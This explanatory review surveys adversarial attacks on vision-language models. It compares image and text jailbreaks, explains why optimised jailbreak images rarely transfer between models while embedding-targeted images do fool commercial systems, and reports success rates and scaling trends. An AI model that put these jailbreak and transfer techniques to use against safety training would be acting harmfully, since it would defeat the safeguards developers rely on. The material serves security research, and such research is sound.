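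The fairest comparison of pictures with text is the search task on MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs. The new attack did better on pictures than on text for all three models, but the gap was only about six points for one of them. The picture attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, while the text attack could change at most 10% of the tokens, about one word in a ten-word caption. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker text results to the discreteness of tokens, but the tight limit on text changes could explain part of the difference.

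Attacking through the picture has no consistent advantage over attacking through text when the attacker only uses misleading words. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared words typed into the prompt, spoken aloud or written in the picture. Against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, typed words succeeded on 59% of questions about what was visible, words in the picture on 50% and spoken words on 24%. On another dataset, typed words also worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but words in the picture worked best against two Gemini Flash models. So the advantage of attacking through pictures comes mainly from their being easier to optimise than text.

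### Text examples that the search missed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chat models produce the offensive language they had been trained to avoid. Using optimised images, they succeeded every time against all four open vision-language models they tested, within 500 gradient steps.

The conditions favored the attacker because the search started from random noise instead of a photograph, so there was no content to preserve, and the size of the change had no real limit. Even so, small changes were enough. Carlini and colleagues describe one model, LLaVA, as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average changes they report differ by a factor of only three to five.

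Searching for adversarial text mostly failed. The word-mixing attack by Guo and colleagues had been highly effective against BERT, a small classifier. With 30 tokens, it succeeded at most 1% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model and the only text model in the test that had safety training. The other method tested, ARCA, which swaps tokens one position at a time, reached 8%.

The attacks on Vicuna might have failed because few adversarial texts existed or because the searches were poor. To separate these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took text from Wikipedia after which GPT-2, an early language model, nearly always produces the same next token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". They then put different token strings in front of the text, up to a million at a time, and recorded every continuation.

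A few strings changed the model's continuation. For example, if an opening bracket comes just before "Barack", the model may close the bracket instead of continuing the name. Carlini and colleagues picked continuations that appeared for about one in a million strings and tested whether each attack could produce them. They had already found a string that worked for each one, so any failure came from the search.

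| Method | Same number of tokens as the known solution | Twice as many | Five times as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 11.1% | 14.6% | 25.8% | 30.6% |
| Guo and colleagues' attack | 3.1% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine in ten solutions, and still missed most of them with ten times as many tokens. Trying a million random strings would find a one-in-a-million solution about 63% of the time. That takes far more runs of the model than a typical gradient attack uses, so the comparison is uneven, but it does show that the gradient was a poor guide. The tests used only GPT-2 and harmless continuations, but GPT-2 is easier to attack than a safety-trained model, so a search that fails there is unlikely to do well elsewhere.

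Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed against safety-trained models, and GCG did so within the same year. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) notes that GCG broke such models and also worked on commercial ones. GCG succeeded on most requests to the Qwen2.5 chat models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested.

Later attacks therefore closed much of the gap in success rates for models without a specific defence. Text is still harder to search than pixels, because GCG has to run the model on many candidate tokens at every step. High success rates also do not show that GCG would pass the brute-force tests, which require one rare continuation.

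### Optimised pictures that work on only one model

In attack transfer, where an attack built on one model is used on another, the order of images and text seems to reverse.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models. They optimised single pictures, each intended to make a model answer many different harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers.

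The adversarial images always worked on the model they were optimized against, whether or not its language model had safety training, and usually did so within 500 gradient steps. They had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps as an image optimized against one, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

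Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases. Most of the models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model and a small network between them, called a projector, that converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. When two models started from identical parts and one was then trained on extra data, a picture built for one partly worked on the other. It raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for.

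Further training weakened the effect. A picture built for a model after one pass through its training data raised the score of the same model after three passes only from about 30% to 40%. If the second model's projector had been trained separately before the projector and language model were trained together, the picture did not transfer at all. Pictures built on eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly to a ninth, unless the ninth had this separate training stage.

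Text attacks worked much better on models from the same collection. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used GCG to build text attacks, with no image, on two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the models' language models came from the same family, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

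The contrast has exceptions, because some text attacks failed completely on some models. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite work by Meade and colleagues as a caution about how widely text attacks transfer.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the attack takes place. An attack on the input changes data that every model receives, whereas an attack on the representation changes the vectors inside one model, and another model may use its own vectors differently.

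Suppose two networks each store an input as two numbers and answer "horse" when their score is positive. For one photograph, the first network stores (3, 1) and uses the first number as its score. The second network always stores the same numbers in reverse order, here (1, 3), and uses the second number as its score. Both scores are 3, and the networks agree on every input, so any changed photograph that fools one also fools the other.

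Suppose the attacker subtracts 4 from the first stored number. The first network now stores (−1, 1) and its score is −1, so it changes its answer. The second network now stores (−3, 3), and its score is still 3.

The general proof replaces the swap with any reversible linear transformation $Q$. If $\phi(x)$ is the first network's representation of input $x$ and $w$ is the list of weights that turns it into a score, the two networks are

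$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

$Q$ cancels, so the networks give the same score for every input, attacked or not. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first network's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ leaves the component of $\delta$ along $w$ unchanged.

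Gupta and colleagues then assume that $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$, and the ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If the representation has $H$ numbers, the average size of this ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H$ equal to 4,096, a common length in language models with 7 billion parameters, this is 0.012. An attack that shifts the first network's score by 10 points would shift the second's by about 0.12 on average, and half the time the shift would be in the direction that makes the attack fail. The chance that the ratio exceeds 0.1 in either direction is below three in a billion.

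Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with $H$, though the paper describes the harm that way. The average ratio falls as $1/\sqrt{H}$, so making the representation four times as long halves it.

### Testing the explanation

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only their random starting values. The networks were about 95% accurate. The researchers took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another class.

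Attacks that changed the pixels worked about as well on other networks as on the ones they were designed against, or slightly worse. Changing the values inside a network worked on that network but rarely on others. Of these internal changes, those at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks had diverged least at that point. Allowing larger changes or attacking up to seven networks together did not help the internal attack transfer.

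However, the pixel attack was allowed large changes, with limits from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the largest allows any picture at all. With limits this large, the attack could draw the target object into the image, which would fool any accurate classifier and people as well. The experiment supports the claim that internal attacks transfer badly, but it is weaker evidence about how well small pixel changes transfer.

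Language models gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors in place of ordinary tokens, like the soft tokens that Zaremba and colleagues used. These attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but transferred well between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with different amounts and kinds of further training. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The optimisation was unstable, though, and changing the random seed often changed the results.

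Gupta and colleagues argue that an adversarial image acts like an attack on a model's representation, because each vision-language model has its own projector. No two models they compared had similar vectors just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model, the attacks did transfer between models, which suggests that the projector prevents image attacks from transferring.

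That result is hard to reconcile with the failure of the optimised token vectors, which enter a language model at the same place. The two results probably differ because many of the vision-language models share a language model, while the models in the token experiment were independent.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a conference version of the work, contrasts a shared tokenizer for text with separate projectors for pictures. However, language models from different developers often have different tokenizers, so they share only the text itself, and they share the pixels of a picture in the same way. Calling a picture an attack on the representation is therefore partly a choice of description, and that description fits best for models that learned language first and had an image encoder added later. Gupta and colleagues did not test models that learn from pictures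 and text together from the start, although Rando and colleagues had found that adversarial pictures fail to transfer between those as well.

### Pictures that do transfer

Other attacks with a different aim have transferred to commercial models with great success. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different picture. They used only three open versions of CLIP to move the embedding of the altered photograph towards that of the target picture. An automatic judge compared the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture.

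| Largest change per pixel value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The attack also succeeded on 94% of pictures with o1, so reasoning did not help. The judge accepted fairly loose matches. When Li and colleagues required the description to include every keyword for the target picture, success at 16/255 fell to 13% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude 3.5.

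The difference in aim probably explains why these pictures transfer and those of Schaeffer and colleagues do not. Image encoders' outputs differ in many details but mostly match on whether a picture shows a cat. An attacker who changes a photograph so that several encoders register it as more like a cat can therefore expect the change to work on another encoder. Getting a language model to ignore its safety training requires unusual vectors that don't have the same meaning across models. Li and colleagues found that earlier attacks often failed because their changes looked like uniform noise, without recognisable details of the target.

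*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that attacks on LLaVA worked best when built on the same encoder that LLaVA uses, which fits the idea that transfer depends on how closely two models' representations agree. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that attacks that transfer well from one model to another do not always transfer well in the other direction, even though the similarity between the two models is the same both ways.

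Attacks also often fail to transfer between encoders. In the shared-space models that Zhang and colleagues studied, adversarial images built on one encoder with a budget of 8/255 fooled a different encoder 31% to 44% of the time in an ImageNet task. With full access to the target encoder, the same method succeeded at least 94% of the time.

Newer commercial models remain vulnerable. An improved version of Li and colleagues' attack, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), succeeded on 60% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude had been the hardest of the three to fool in 2025, so differences between developers' models can reverse within a year or so, and they are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

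### From small models to large ones

An attacker usually builds an attack on small open models and aims it at a larger one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, varied how many models the attacker builds on. With $T$ image classifiers, up to 64, the success rate against a new classifier followed

$$\text{attack success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the model under attack and the target. Each doubling of the number of source models adds the same number of percentage points, until success approaches 100%. The law also held for classifiers with adversarial training. This is a kind of scale that helps the attacker, and it seems to conflict with the failure of Schaeffer and colleagues' groups of eight. The difference is probably again that Liu and colleagues wanted the model to see a particular object.

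They then built pictures on 12 versions of CLIP and showed them to nine vision-language models. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description mentioned the target, which was a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. Averaged over the five targets, the results for the two models with a stated size were:

| Model | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 84% |
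| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 38% | 79% |

The Llama model has about 13 times as many parameters as the other model, but attacks on it succeeded only five or six percentage points less often. The two models differ in design and training, so this gap may have nothing to do with size. The attack images were built on CLIP encoders, which have at most a few billion parameters, so images built on small networks can fool much larger models. In another test, Phi-3-vision was the most robust of three open models, although it was the smallest.

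Some of these successful attacks may not reflect errors by the model. A description that mentions a cat counts as a success even if it also names the original object. Liu and colleagues write that at 16/255 or more, the original picture loses its influence and the attack becomes a way of generating images, so people might see the target too.

For text, Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier result that GCG strings built on Vicuna, a fairly small open model, raised harmfulness scores by about 24 percentage points on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Text attacks can therefore transfer to much larger models too, though they lose much of their strength.

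None of these experiments isolates the effect of size on attack transfer. The models Schaeffer and colleagues tested contained language models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, but the attack images transferred to almost none of them, so there is no trend with size to measure. A cleaner experiment would build attacks on small models and test them on larger ones trained the same way. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a similar design for ordinary image classifiers, with and without adversarial training.

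Theory gives no clear prediction either. Larger models usually have longer internal vectors, so under the random-rotation formula an attack on the representation should transfer less well between them. But Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that different models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If that continues, attack images that now work on only one model might start to work on many.
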